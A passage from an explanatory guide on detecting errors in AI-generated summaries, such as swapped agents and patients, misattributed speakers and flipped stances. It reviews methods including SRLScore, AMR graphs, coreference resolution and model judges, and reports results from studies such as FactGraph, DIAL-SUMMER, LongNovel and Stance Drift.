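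The lawsuit in the court story can be missed in the same way. In "Halden's lawsuit against the tenants' union reached court", the only verb is "reached", and its agent is the whole phrase "Halden's lawsuit against the tenants' union". Both parties are inside that one slot, so the comparison doesn't check who sued whom. A stance inversion can go completely undetected. In "Councillor Ruiz, a supporter of the rent cap, criticised the ruling", the only verb is "criticised", and with clean labels its tuple scores 1. A headline without a verb has no tuples, so the formula divides by zero.

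Labelers do poorly on nouns unless they are trained on many labeled examples. Orlando and colleagues trained a strong system only on verbs, and its F1 for roles was 84.7 on verbs and 16.4 on nouns. Adding nouns to the training data raised the noun score to 76.1, but the same system scored only 59.1 on a broader collection of events. Nouns are difficult partly because PropBank doesn't link the noun "theft" to the verb "steal", so learning to identify the thief with one word does little to help a system identify the thief with the other.

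Semantic role labels can miss the event that a checker needs to compare. *FACTIFY-5WQA* (Rani, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2023), a fact-checking dataset, converts role labels into questions about who, what, when, where and why. One of its claims begins "Moderna's lawsuits against Pfizer-BioNTech show", but the labeler's output omits the lawsuits. It lists only the verbs "were" and "started", and the entry for "who" is empty. The paper's separate question generator produced a question about who sued whom because it worked from the text of the claim. A checker that relied on the labels alone would have had nothing to compare.

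*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) covers both verbs and nouns and replaces the numbered roles with plain questions. Its method, QASemConsistency, splits a summary into question-and-answer pairs, each about one participant or detail of one event. A person or a program then decides whether the source supports each pair. For the role inversion, the pairs would be roughly "Who sued someone? Halden Properties" and "Who did someone sue? The tenants' union", and the source supports neither.

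This wording lets people without training in linguistics do the checking, and it shows them where the error is. In one of Cattan and colleagues' examples, a summary says that a man died of measles, while the source says that the cause of death was still unclear. The source supports the pair "Who died? A man" but not "How someone died? From measles". For 27 percent of the events in their data, the source supported some but not all of the pairs.

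However, splitting an event this finely can let a false sentence pass. Suppose a source says that the union sued Halden and that Halden sued its insurer, and a summary says that the union sued the insurer. The union did sue someone, and someone did sue the insurer, so a checker that judged each pair in isolation could accept both. SRLScore compares whole tuples and would give the sentence 2/3. QASemConsistency's overall score is the share of supported pairs, so here too one swap in a long summary has little effect on the score.

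### Meaning graphs

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) records a whole sentence as a graph. Its nodes are events and things, and its labeled links show how they relate. A simplified graph of "The court did not accept the denial" looks like this:

```
(a / accept-01
    :polarity -
    :ARG0 (c / court)
    :ARG1 (d / deny-01))
```

The minus sign marks negation, and the numbers after the verbs identify their senses. AMR has turned the noun "denial" into the event "deny", which helps when a sentence expresses an event as a noun. Active and passive versions of a sentence should have the same graph. However, AMR takes its verb senses from PropBank, so "buy" and "sell" remain separate events.

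Graphs also show when one event is nested inside another. *FactGraph* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an article reporting that Donald Trump had considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller. In the summary, Trump "has said he will fire" Mueller. Trump is the agent and Mueller the patient of "fire" in both texts, so that tuple looks correct by itself. But "fire" is nested under "consider" in the article's graph, and the summary's graph has no "consider" node.

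Measuring how much two graphs overlap is still a poor test. At its simplest, the graph of the union suing Halden has three nodes and two links. Reversing the roles keeps all three nodes and makes both links wrong, so three of the five parts still match. In a longer sentence, the two wrong links would be a smaller fraction of the graph. Ribeiro and colleagues measured overlap between the graphs of summaries and their sources, and found that its correlation with human judgments of factuality was only 0.07 to 0.13, no better than ROUGE-L's 0.13.

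Their own checker, FactGraph, learns from examples instead. It selects the five source sentences most similar to a summary sentence, converts all six into graphs, and processes the graphs alongside the original text. A classifier then labels the summary sentence factual or not. On 600 test items, its balanced accuracy was 87.6 percent, compared with 83.9 percent for a text-only classifier trained on the same human labels and additional artificial errors.

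The 87.6 percent figure probably overstates how well FactGraph would do on one kind of document. Its balanced accuracy was 76.0 percent on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries alone and 69.9 percent on XSum alone. XSum summaries contain errors far more often, so a classifier can score higher on the combined test just by recognizing which collection a summary comes from.

Most of FactGraph's performance comes from the text. On development data, Ribeiro and colleagues found a balanced accuracy of 77.7 percent with graphs alone, 88.4 percent with text alone and 91.2 percent with both. A variant that checks each link in the summary's graph separately is more useful to a reviewer because it can identify the doubtful relation.

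*AMRFact* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses graphs only to make training data. It converts accurate summary sentences into graphs, introduces errors, and turns the graphs back into fluent text. Some of these errors invert the meaning by exchanging the agent and the patient, adding or removing a negation, or replacing a verb with its opposite. A text-only checker then learns to tell the altered sentences from the originals.

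AMRFact averaged 68.2 percent balanced accuracy over two sets of news summaries. A checker that prompted GPT-4 Turbo averaged 67.9 percent, a difference too small to tell which is better. Qiu and colleagues report no separate result for swapped agents and patients, which they group with wrong names and numbers. Leaving that group out of the training data lowered AMRFact's average by less than two points.

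To prepare the data, Qiu and colleagues use an entailment model to compare each damaged sentence with its original, and they discard the damaged version if the model predicts with high confidence that the original still supports it. This removes sentences whose meaning did not change. Without this filter and a second one for relevance, the average fell to 61.1 percent. But a model that is not sensitive enough to word order could make the same confident prediction about a sentence with swapped roles, and the filter would then discard some of the most valuable examples.

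### Entailment with graphs

A model can have the right roles in its input and still not use them. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tested whether AMR helps models decide if one sentence follows from another. They trained versions of BERT on text, on graphs or on both. They then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shared words, in which half the pairs are entailments.

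In one pair of the kind Min, Yang and Wein discuss, the first sentence is "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and the second is "The scientist advised the judge." The second doesn't follow from the first, and the graphs show why, since the scientist is ARG1 in one and ARG0 in the other. Yet the models trained only on graphs answered "entailment" for 98.3 percent of all HANS pairs, compared with 94.7 percent for models trained on text. The graph models therefore caught at most 3.4 percent of the false pairs, even if all their rejections were correct. The researchers think these models learned to match people and verbs across the two graphs, much as text models match words.

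GPT-4o, which received the graphs in its prompt without further training, did somewhat better. On HANS, its accuracy rose from 82 percent with text alone to 87 percent with text and graphs. On MNLI, a collection of more ordinary sentence pairs, it fell from 91 to 75 percent. The graphs made GPT-4o more likely to answer "no", which helps on a test full of misleading similarities but hurts elsewhere. One cause is that rewording can greatly change a graph. "Everything you're looking for is available" and "Everything can be found" mean nearly the same thing in context, but the graphs of the full sentences scored only 27.7 out of 100 for overlap. Adding graphs to a prompt might help a reviewer catch more swaps, but it would probably also produce more false alarms.

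### Errors in the labels

Mistakes by the software that produces the labels or graphs carry over into all these checks. SRLScore uses a labeler from AllenNLP, a software library that has been in maintenance mode since December 2022 and no longer works well with newer tools. Youm and colleagues built a replacement that is about ten times faster and roughly as accurate. On a standard test of 11,289 sentences, AllenNLP's F1 was 86.7, and versions of the new labeler scored between 86.2 and 87.5.

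Running both labelers and trusting them wherever they agree would be a limited safeguard. The AllenNLP labeler and the fastest version of the new one gave the same wrong label to about 11 percent of all words, and their disagreements would reveal only about a fifth of AllenNLP's errors. This is unsurprising, because the two have similar designs and learned from the same data. Many of the errors concern where a phrase begins or ends, or minor details such as manner, and would not change who did what to whom. But Youm and colleagues found that, where the labelers disagreed, about half of the roles they missed were the core roles ARG0 to ARG2, which a check for inversions depends on.

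General language models can also label roles, but their accuracy depends heavily on training. *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 PropBank's descriptions of each verb's roles and let it correct its own output. Without further training, its F1 was about 7, or 19 if the prompt identified the verbs. Training on labeled sentences raised these scores to 85.6 and 88.1, level with the best specialized labelers. Self-correction contributed little, and several rounds were worse than one or two.

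Using a larger model does not close the gap by itself. Youm and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, definitions of the roles but no examples, and its F1 was 42.2. Adding an analysis of each sentence's grammar raised this to 44.3, mainly because the model marked phrase boundaries more accurately. Examples seem to matter more. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, ChatGPT scored 82.8 when the prompt identified the verbs and included similar sentences with their labels.

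The models may have understood who did what despite these low scores, because the tests give credit only if the verb, the label and the exact boundaries of the phrase are all correct. In one sentence, gpt-oss-120b marked "Fruit" as the agent of "fetches", while the official answer also included a long clause describing the fruit. The test counts that as an error, but it wouldn't matter in a search for swapped parties. A model also has to learn PropBank's numbering convention, which it doesn't need for an ordinary question like "Who sued whom?" A reviewer who wants to use a language model for this comparison can ask it that question about the source and the summary separately, then compare the two answers.

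## Following names, pronouns and speakers

Two answers to "Who sued whom?" are easy to compare if both use the same names for the parties, but documents seldom use one name throughout. A news report on the court story might call the landlord "Halden Properties" in one sentence, "the company" in the next and "it" after that. A program that matches names letter by letter would count these as three different parties.

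This problem occurs even in the four-sentence story, where the source sentence is "Halden denied owing any deposits". If a summary uses the full name and reads "Halden Properties denied owing any deposits", exact matching finds the same verb and patient but a different agent, so the sentence scores 2/3. The claimant swap, "The union denied owing any deposits", also scores 2/3, so the score can't distinguish a longer name from the wrong party.

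Pronouns can also make a false sentence match its source perfectly. The agent in the Butner sentence is "he" in both the article about Larry Hall and the alleged AI Overview about James Keene. To catch the error, a checker has to replace "he" with a name in each text, and it may need the user's search query to find Keene's name.

### Clusters and wrong links

A coreference resolver is software that sorts the expressions in a text into clusters, each referring to one person or thing. In a longer version of the court story, one cluster might hold "Halden Properties", "Halden", "the company" and "it", and another "the tenants' union" and "the union". A checker can then compare parties instead of words. The source and the summary have separate clusters, so the checker also has to match clusters between the two texts, usually through a name that appears in both.

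The comparison is only as good as the links. Suppose the source reads:

> The tenants' union sued Halden Properties. It denied owing any deposits.

A person would take "it" to mean Halden, since a defendant has a reason to deny a debt. But a pronoun resolver might link "it" to the union, the subject of the previous sentence. The table shows how exact matching would score a true and a false summary sentence in that case.

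| What the resolver does with "it" | True: "Halden Properties denied owing any deposits." | False: "The tenants' union denied owing any deposits." |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Links it to Halden Properties | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Links it to the tenants' union | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The wrong link causes a false alarm about the true sentence and hides the swap in the false one. A reviewer would do better without a resolver, because then the false sentence would at least not score higher than the true one.

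A chain of links can do more damage. If the resolver links "it" to the union, "the company" to "it", and "the company" to Halden Properties, both parties end up in one cluster. The checker then treats them as the same party, so "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union" matches the source.

Resolvers make enough mistakes for this to matter. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025) reports that the best resolver in a competition scored 76.1 out of 100 on one English collection and 81.8 on another. These scores cover whole clusters of expressions, so they are not the share of pronouns resolved correctly.

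### Trying every name

*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* describes an optional coreference step in SRLScore. The step copies each tuple once for every combination of names in the clusters, so it doesn't have to choose one name for each party. If Halden has four names and the union has two, the tuple for the lawsuit becomes 4 × 2 = 8 tuples. The program does this for both texts, so a single comparison can become 8 × 8 = 64 comparisons. A summary tuple gets the full score if any version of the source tuple uses the same names.

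Because clusters include pronouns, this method can still miss a swap. If "it" means Halden in the source and the union in the summary, both texts produce a tuple in which "it" denies owing deposits, and the two tuples match exactly. The final score also averages over all the copies of the summary's tuples, so events whose participants have many names count more.

The table shows how the step changed SRLScore's correlation with human ratings of factuality. The times are averages for the CNN and Daily Mail set.

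| | QAGS, XSum | QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail | SummEval | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without coreference | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 2.35 |
| With coreference | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 19.32 |

XSum probably benefited most because its summaries reword their sources more and so are more likely to rename the parties. Where a summary copies the source's names, a resolver has little to repair and can still add wrong links. But these are small differences on small datasets. Tuning the settings for XSum raised the correlation to 0.33, though that figure is probably optimistic because the settings were chosen to maximize the score on the same dataset.

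At these speeds, checking 10,000 summaries would take about six and a half hours without coreference and 54 hours with it. Fan and colleagues concluded that the extra computing mostly outweighs the benefit.

Other checkers make fewer substitutions. In *FIZZ*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2024) replace pronouns with names in both texts before an entailment model compares them. They found that entailment models struggle when two passages have the same content but one uses a name and the other a pronoun. Replacing the pronoun prevents the false match on "it", but the checker then relies on a single choice of name, which may be wrong.

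*FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024) substitutes names only in the source sentence that best supports a claim. In one example, the claim says that the rugby player Billy Vunipola "is set to return from injury", but the matching source sentence calls him "the 24-years-old player". The entailment model gave this pair only a moderate score of 0.6, so FENICE tries the other expressions linked to the player, including his name, and keeps the highest score. If the original wording remains one of the options, a wrong link can never lower a claim's score and cause a false alarm, though it can raise the score and hide a swap.

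### When the speaker is part of the fact

In a conversation, "I", "you" and "we" refer to different people depending on who is speaking. Suppose Halden's lawyer tells the court, "We owe no deposits." A summary has to replace "we" with a name and record who made the claim. "The union's lawyer said the union owed no deposits" attributes the claim to the wrong side. "Halden owed no deposits" names the right company but presents its claim as fact, even though the court did not accept it.

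A program can resolve "I" in a transcript by copying the speaker's label, as long as the label is right. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system for correcting wrong labels. A language model summarizes what each speaker said, and when someone points out a mistake, a model identifies which label to change. If nobody notices the mistake, a summary can be faithful to the transcript and still credit the wrong person. Comparing the summary with the transcript won't reveal the error, so a reviewer who doubts an important quote has to check the recording.

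*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in conversation summaries into two levels. Dialogue-level errors concern speakers and turns, and within-turn errors concern what someone said.

| Level | Error | What the summary does |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Wrong turn sequence | Puts turns in the wrong order |
| Dialogue | Missed turn | Leaves out a whole turn |
| Dialogue | Speaker misattribution | Swaps or confuses the speakers |
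| Dialogue | Speaker identity bias | Assumes a speaker's gender, race or similar trait |
| Dialogue | Viewpoint distortion | Presents something a speaker said as a fact |
| Within turn | Wrong linking | Connects the wrong items |
| Within turn | Changed meaning | Alters a word or phrase so that the meaning changes |
| Within turn | Extrinsic conversation | Adds something nobody said |
| Within turn | Extrinsic context | Adds an outside explanation |
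| Within turn | Missed conversation | Leaves out any detail |

One of their examples is a conversation about recipes. The human says a recipe sounds "very yummy", and a summary that attributes this opinion to the assistant contains a speaker misattribution, which is a claimant swap. The assistant also says it is looking up a recipe. Summarizing this as "The assistant began looking up a recipe" is a viewpoint distortion, because the conversation shows only that the assistant said so. This is the same error as lost attribution in the labeling procedure. Wrong linking, such as changing "roasted beets and potato salad" to "roasted potato and beet salad", is closer to a role inversion.

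Ramnath and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B summarize 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, each with 4 to 20 turns. Two annotators checked each summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. At least one hallucination appeared in 70.3 percent of the summaries, not counting omissions and viewpoint distortions. Viewpoint distortions appeared in 20.8 percent, and dialogue-level hallucinations appeared in 24 percent. The dialogue-level errors were all misattributed speakers or wrong turn order, since no summary made assumptions about a speaker's identity. Misattribution therefore affected at most about a quarter of the summaries.

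These conversations had only two participants, labeled "Human" and "Assistant", so keeping them apart should have been fairly easy. That would probably be harder in a meeting of several people with similar jobs.

Viewpoint distortions were most common at the start of a summary, while speaker misattributions were mostly in the middle. The early distortions often occurred because the human had opened the conversation by explaining why they were asking, and the summary repeated the explanation as fact.

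The researchers then tested whether four language models could find the errors. Each model received the conversation, the summary, a definition of one error and some examples. It checked each sentence of the summary, and the researchers combined the results of five runs. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries, in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Speaker misattribution | Viewpoint distortion | Wrong linking | Changed meaning |
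|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.8 | 78.0 | 68.8 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 58.7 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

Three of the judges were noticeably better than chance at finding misattributed speakers, but none was accurate enough to use alone. Suppose a judge is 73 percent accurate on both faulty and correct summaries, and 20 out of 100 summaries misattribute a speaker. The judge would catch about 15 of the 20 but flag about 22 correct summaries. The judges had every turn and its label, so missing context doesn't explain the mistakes.

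The near-chance scores for changed meaning may partly reflect a difference in standards, as Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate changes their annotators counted as errors. They also consider viewpoint distortion acceptable in low-stakes summaries but a problem in records such as a bank's account of a conversation with a customer. An organization should decide whether such distortion is acceptable for its purposes before it uses a judge, since the judge's flags will otherwise mix serious errors with harmless shortcuts.

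### Characters in a long novel

In a long document, a name and the pronoun that refers to it can be chapters apart. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect errors in summaries of Chinese and English fiction. The source passages come in four lengths, from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens.

The researchers built the benchmark from summaries written by people, using language models to rewrite some of them with errors of eight types. One type, "entity hallucination", includes pronoun errors, swaps of subject and object, and wrong names. In the instructions' example of a pronoun error, Li Qiang hands Wang Wei a glass of water. Wang Wei thanks Li Qiang in the original, but in the altered version Li Qiang does the thanking. For a swap, "A thanked B for defeating the enemy" becomes "B thanked A for defeating the enemy". The instructions rule out changing "A and B ate together" to "B and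 A ate together", because the meaning stays the same.

The test set has 600 summaries, half of them faulty. Just over half of the faulty summaries contain planted errors. The rest contain errors that models made while summarizing normally and that other models identified. Two people validated 204 of the summaries by comparing faulty and sound versions side by side. They agreed closely on entity errors (0.95 after correcting for chance).

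In the main test, models rated how consistent each summary was with its source. The table shows their balanced accuracy, in percent, for each source length.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 |
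| Qwen3-32B, trained on LongNovel | 77.5 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

The paper concludes that accuracy tends to fall as the source gets longer, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did at least as well on the longest texts as on the shortest. GPT-5.2-chat's drop at 100,000 tokens could be chance, because that test had only 100 summaries and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 65 to 82 percent.

The order of the prompt greatly affected some models' scores. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent when the summary came after the source and 40 percent when it came first. GPT-5.2-chat lost only three points from the same change. Putting the summary last takes no extra work, so it is a sensible default.

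*LongNovel* also measures how often a model identified the particular error in a faulty summary. Changed events and numbers were the easiest to find, errors of order and cause were generally the hardest, and entity errors were in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 79 percent of the changed events, and GPT-5.2-chat identified 83 percent of the changed numbers but only 36 percent of the errors in the order of events. *LongNovel* does not score pronoun errors and swaps separately, so a model could do well on entity errors by noticing wrong names while missing many swaps.

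First-person speech can easily lead to a swap. In one novel, Chen Ying says that her talent is learning an object's past by touching it, but the summary gives this talent to Gao Yang, the man she is talking to. Qwen3-32B rated the summary a perfect match. In a second example, a narrator called only "I" kneels at his master's grave for three thousand years. The summary attributes this to Su Qin, a character introduced in a later chapter. No sentence in the source links Su Qin to the grave, so a checker has to work out who "I" is before it can detect the error.

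A model judge's rating can also contradict its explanation. When Qwen3-8B checked a summary of *Sense and Sensibility*, it wrote that the summary had confused the brothers Robert and Edward Ferrars, but still gave it a passing score. Users of model judges should keep the explanations and search them for errors that the scores don't reflect.

Dividing a long source into shorter passages can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. LongNovel checked summaries piece by piece against selected parts of the source. If a summary sentence began with a pronoun, it was kept with the sentence before. Even so, DeepSeek-v3 fell from 68 to 51 percent at 64,000 tokens, mainly because it rejected 84 percent of the sound summaries. One rejected piece failed the whole summary, so the model's mistakes added up. GPT-5.2-chat made fewer mistakes per piece and rose slightly, from 81 to 83 percent.

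### When to run a resolver

A separate resolver is worth running when a checker compares exact words or single sentences and either text refers to a party by a pronoun or an unfamiliar description. It adds little if both texts use the same names, or if a language model reads the whole source. It matters most when a pronoun could refer to either of two parties of the same kind, such as two organizations or two men.

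A reviewer can avoid most of SRLScore's extra comparisons by resolving names and pronouns only in the summary sentence and the source passage it appears to come from. If "it" could mean either Halden or the union, the checker can run the comparison once with each. The choice matters only if the two verdicts differ, and in that case a person should read the passage and decide, so that a doubtful link doesn't determine the result unnoticed.

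Language models can often resolve references themselves, but their performance depends on how the task is set. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reviews an experiment by Le and Ritter in which prompted models were competitive at grouping expressions that the researchers had already marked. When the models also had to find the expressions, they did worse than trained resolvers but better than older rule-based systems. In the 2025 competition, too, the best scores from systems based on language models were several points below those of the best trained resolver, at 69.8 and 70.4 on the two English collections.

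Those scores may understate what the models can do. Another study in the same review found that models that scored poorly on standard benchmarks often seemed to resolve references correctly when a person read their answers. A reviewer only needs to sort out the few expressions that determine who did or said something, not group every expression in a document into clusters.

It is therefore better to ask a model about one expression at a time. A reviewer could give the model the full source, point to "It denied owing any deposits", and ask which party "it" refers to and which words in the source support that answer. The reviewer can then replace "It" with the party's name and compare the sentence with the summary. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the leading models, but asking for the supporting words lets a person check the answer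 in a few seconds.

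## Checking whether a speaker's position survives

A summary can name the right speaker and report every event correctly but still reverse the speaker's position. In the court story, Councillor Ruiz "had opposed the rent cap" before criticizing the ruling. A summary that says Ruiz supported the cap can still describe the lawsuit, the denial, the ruling and Ruiz's criticism correctly, so a checker that compares events will find almost nothing wrong.

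### Holder, target and direction

A position, or stance, has a holder, a target and a direction. If the source says that Ruiz opposed the rent cap, Ruiz is the holder, the rent cap is the target, and the direction is against. Changing "opposed" to "backed" reverses the direction. So does dropping "not" from "did not support the rent cap". A change of target can be harder to spot. "Ruiz, who had opposed scrapping the rent cap" still contains the words "opposed" and "rent cap", but Ruiz is now in favor of the cap.

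A text's tone is a poor guide to its writer's position. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish stance from sentiment, the good or bad feeling in a text. They compare a sad message about Hillary Clinton's defeat with a happy one about Donald Trump's victory, and write that both favor Clinton. The sad message does, but someone pleased that Trump had won would normally have opposed her. Here specialists on stance reversed a position themselves, and the mistake is easy to miss.

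Bhattacharya and colleagues also distinguish a stance, which people generally express in public, from an attitude, which they may keep to themselves. A faithful summary includes only what the source expresses. For example, it shouldn't include the claim that Ruiz sympathized with Halden. A reader might guess that because Ruiz criticized a ruling that went against Halden's denial, but it isn't in the story.

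### Writing a position and reading it back

The most detailed measurements of lost positions come from *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, October 2026), which tested whether language models could identify a position from the arguments they had written for it. The study used 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax". For each proposition, a model received one of five positions, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and wrote an argument of at most 100 words without naming the position. In a separate call with no access to the earlier exchange, the same model saw only the proposition and the argument and chose one of the five positions. Each model wrote about 56,000 arguments, 100 for every position on every proposition.

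The results for each proposition fill a five-by-five transition matrix. Each row is a position the model started from, each column is a position it read back, and each cell gives the probability of reading back the column's position after starting from the row's. If the model preserved every position perfectly, the diagonal cells would all be 1 and the rest would be 0. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal cells across all 112 propositions. Random guessing would give a rate of 0.2.

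For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the averages on the diagonal were:

| Starting position | Share read back unchanged |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 |
| Agree | 0.147 |
| Neutral | 0.703 |
| Disagree | 0.136 |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 |

The preservation rate is therefore (0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.593. None of the nine models exceeded 0.7 with the standard prompts. GPT-5.4 almost always preserved extreme positions but rarely preserved moderate ones.

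Liu and colleagues sort the 20 cells off the diagonal into five patterns of drift. The table shows each pattern's share of the total for GPT-5.4 and gemma-3n-E4B, a small open-weight model from Google.

| Pattern | What happens to the position | GPT-5.4 | gemma-3n-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | A moderate position becomes the extreme one on the same side | 0.328 | 0.165 |
| Moderation | An extreme position becomes the moderate one on the same side | 0.002 | 0.041 |
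| Moderation to neutral | Any other position becomes "Neutral" | 0.000 | 0.082 |
| Flipping | A position on one side becomes one on the other | 0.018 | 0.178 |
| Deviation from neutrality | "Neutral" becomes any other position | 0.059 | 0.016 |

### Flips and exaggeration

Only flipping is a stance inversion. Polarization, which made up about four-fifths of GPT-5.4's drift, is like a summary saying Ruiz "fiercely opposed" a cap that Ruiz only had doubts about. That is unfair to Ruiz, but readers would still know which side Ruiz was on.

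The preservation rate treats both errors alike. Adding the polarization and moderation rates to it gives the share of positions that stayed on the same side, counting "Neutral" as its own side.

| Model | Same position | Same side | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.954 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.923 | 0.018 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.683 | 0.888 | 0.069 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.673 | 0.852 | 0.078 |
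| GPT-4o-mini | 0.570 | 0.838 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-A3B | 0.545 | 0.826 | 0.052 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | 0.773 | 0.103 |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.178 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.438 | 0.683 | 0.180 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B have almost the same preservation rate, but Llama-3.3-70B flipped positions about 14 times as often. The flip rates in the last column are therefore more useful for choosing a model when it matters which side an argument takes. They are slightly too low for that purpose because they include neutral arguments, which can't flip. Among arguments that started on a side, gemma-3n-E4B flipped 22 percent and GPT-5.4 about 2 percent.

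Polarization was more common than moderation in all nine models. If the models only had trouble judging how strongly people felt, they should have erred in both directions about equally often. The task may contribute to the exaggeration, since a 100-word argument for one side leaves little room to show doubt.

These rates come from short texts on policy questions in which models argued for positions the researchers had assigned, not from summaries. The same model wrote and read each text. A summarizer has the speaker's own words to work from, which should help.

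### Asking the model to check itself

Changes to the prompt hardly affected GPT-4o-mini's preservation rate of 0.570. Reversing the order of the options gave 0.584, averaging five readings with shuffled options gave 0.569, and adding worked examples gave 0.573. Having the model choose a position in words before it chose a letter raised flipping from 0.097 to 0.169. It also lowered the preservation rate to 0.559, judging by the rates for the five positions, though the paper's text gives 0.589.

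The researchers also tried reflection. They told the writing model to compare its draft with the assigned position and revise it if the two did not match, and they told the reading model to check its choice against the argument. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.586 with this method. For GPT-5.4, they first worded the instruction as a review by an impartial third party, then also set the model's reasoning effort to medium.

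| GPT-5.4 setup | Same position | Same side | "Agree" flipped | "Neutral" preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 0.593 | 0.923 | 0.076 | 0.703 |
| Reflection | 0.613 | 0.898 | 0.192 | 0.699 |
| Third-party reflection | 0.637 | 0.880 | 0.252 | 0.721 |
| Third-party reflection with medium reasoning | 0.775 | 0.913 | 0.010 | 0.607 |

Reflection improved the preservation rate but made the worst error, reversing the position, more common. Fewer "Agree" arguments ended up as "Agree strongly", but a quarter of all "Agree" arguments ended up on the opposite side when the model reflected as a third party. Liu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes mistake cautious support for opposition. Reflection may have led the model to soften its "Agree" arguments until they no longer supported the proposition, although the study did not test this.

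More reasoning removed most of these flips. But the share of positions on the same side was 0.913, slightly below the 0.923 for standard prompts, because the model now placed neutral arguments on one side more often. Nearly all of the gain from 0.593 to 0.775 therefore came from judging intensity better. The study did not test medium reasoning without reflection, so it is unclear whether the reflection prompt still helped.

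### Twenty arguments for the wrong side

A model with a low average flip rate can still flip a particular proposition every time. GPT-5.4's flip rate for "Agree" was 0.076, the same rate it would have if eight or nine of the 112 propositions always flipped and the rest never did. One proposition, "The use of AI should be abandoned", came close to always flipping.

Liu and colleagues had nine people, working without AI, each label the same 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on this proposition, 20 for each assigned position. The most common human label for each argument became the reference. If the reference differed from the assigned position, GPT-5.4 had failed to argue that position. If GPT-5.4's own most common label differed from the reference, the model had misread the argument.

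| Assigned position | Went wrong in the writing | Misread by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agree | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Neutral | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Disagree | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

People read all 20 "Agree" arguments as "Disagree". One of them opens, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." Readers can't recover the assigned position from that. People read all 20 "Disagree" arguments as intended, but GPT-5.4 labeled them "Disagree strongly". A reviewer can't detect a position that the model flipped while writing a fluent summary by rereading the summary, and needs to check the source instead.

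The wording of the proposition may partly explain the reversal. Agreeing that AI should be abandoned means opposing AI, so a model could lose track of which side it should take and defend AI instead. The researchers often saw flips and misreadings in propositions with words such as "ban" and in arguments full of negations. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because every "Agree strongly" argument was on the correct side. Perhaps mild agreement with such a drastic proposal led the model to compromise by arguing for keeping AI.

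Individual annotators chose the reference label 74 percent of the time, while single readings by GPT-5.4 matched it 47 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because each annotator's vote helped decide the reference label. It also counts differences in intensity as errors. Because labeling took each person about four hours, the study covers only one proposition, which is also the paper's main example of flipping. The results show that flips can start in the writing, but not how often that happens on other subjects.

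Some separate evidence suggests that models handle negation poorly. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four open-weight models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, how far they agreed with 239 policy statements and rewritten versions of them. Passives and other rearrangements kept the meaning, so a consistent model would give much the same answer. Adding "not" or replacing a word with its opposite, such as "able" with "unable", reversed the meaning, so the model should have changed sides.

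The researchers counted only pairs in which the model took a clear side on both versions. Depending on the type of rewrite, the smaller Gemma model took the wrong side in 3.5 to 27 percent of these pairs, and the larger Qwen model in 0 to 14.3 percent. Negations and opposites caused the most failures. The study measured the models' own opinions, though, so it is only indirect evidence about how they report someone else's.

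### When an accusation becomes a fact

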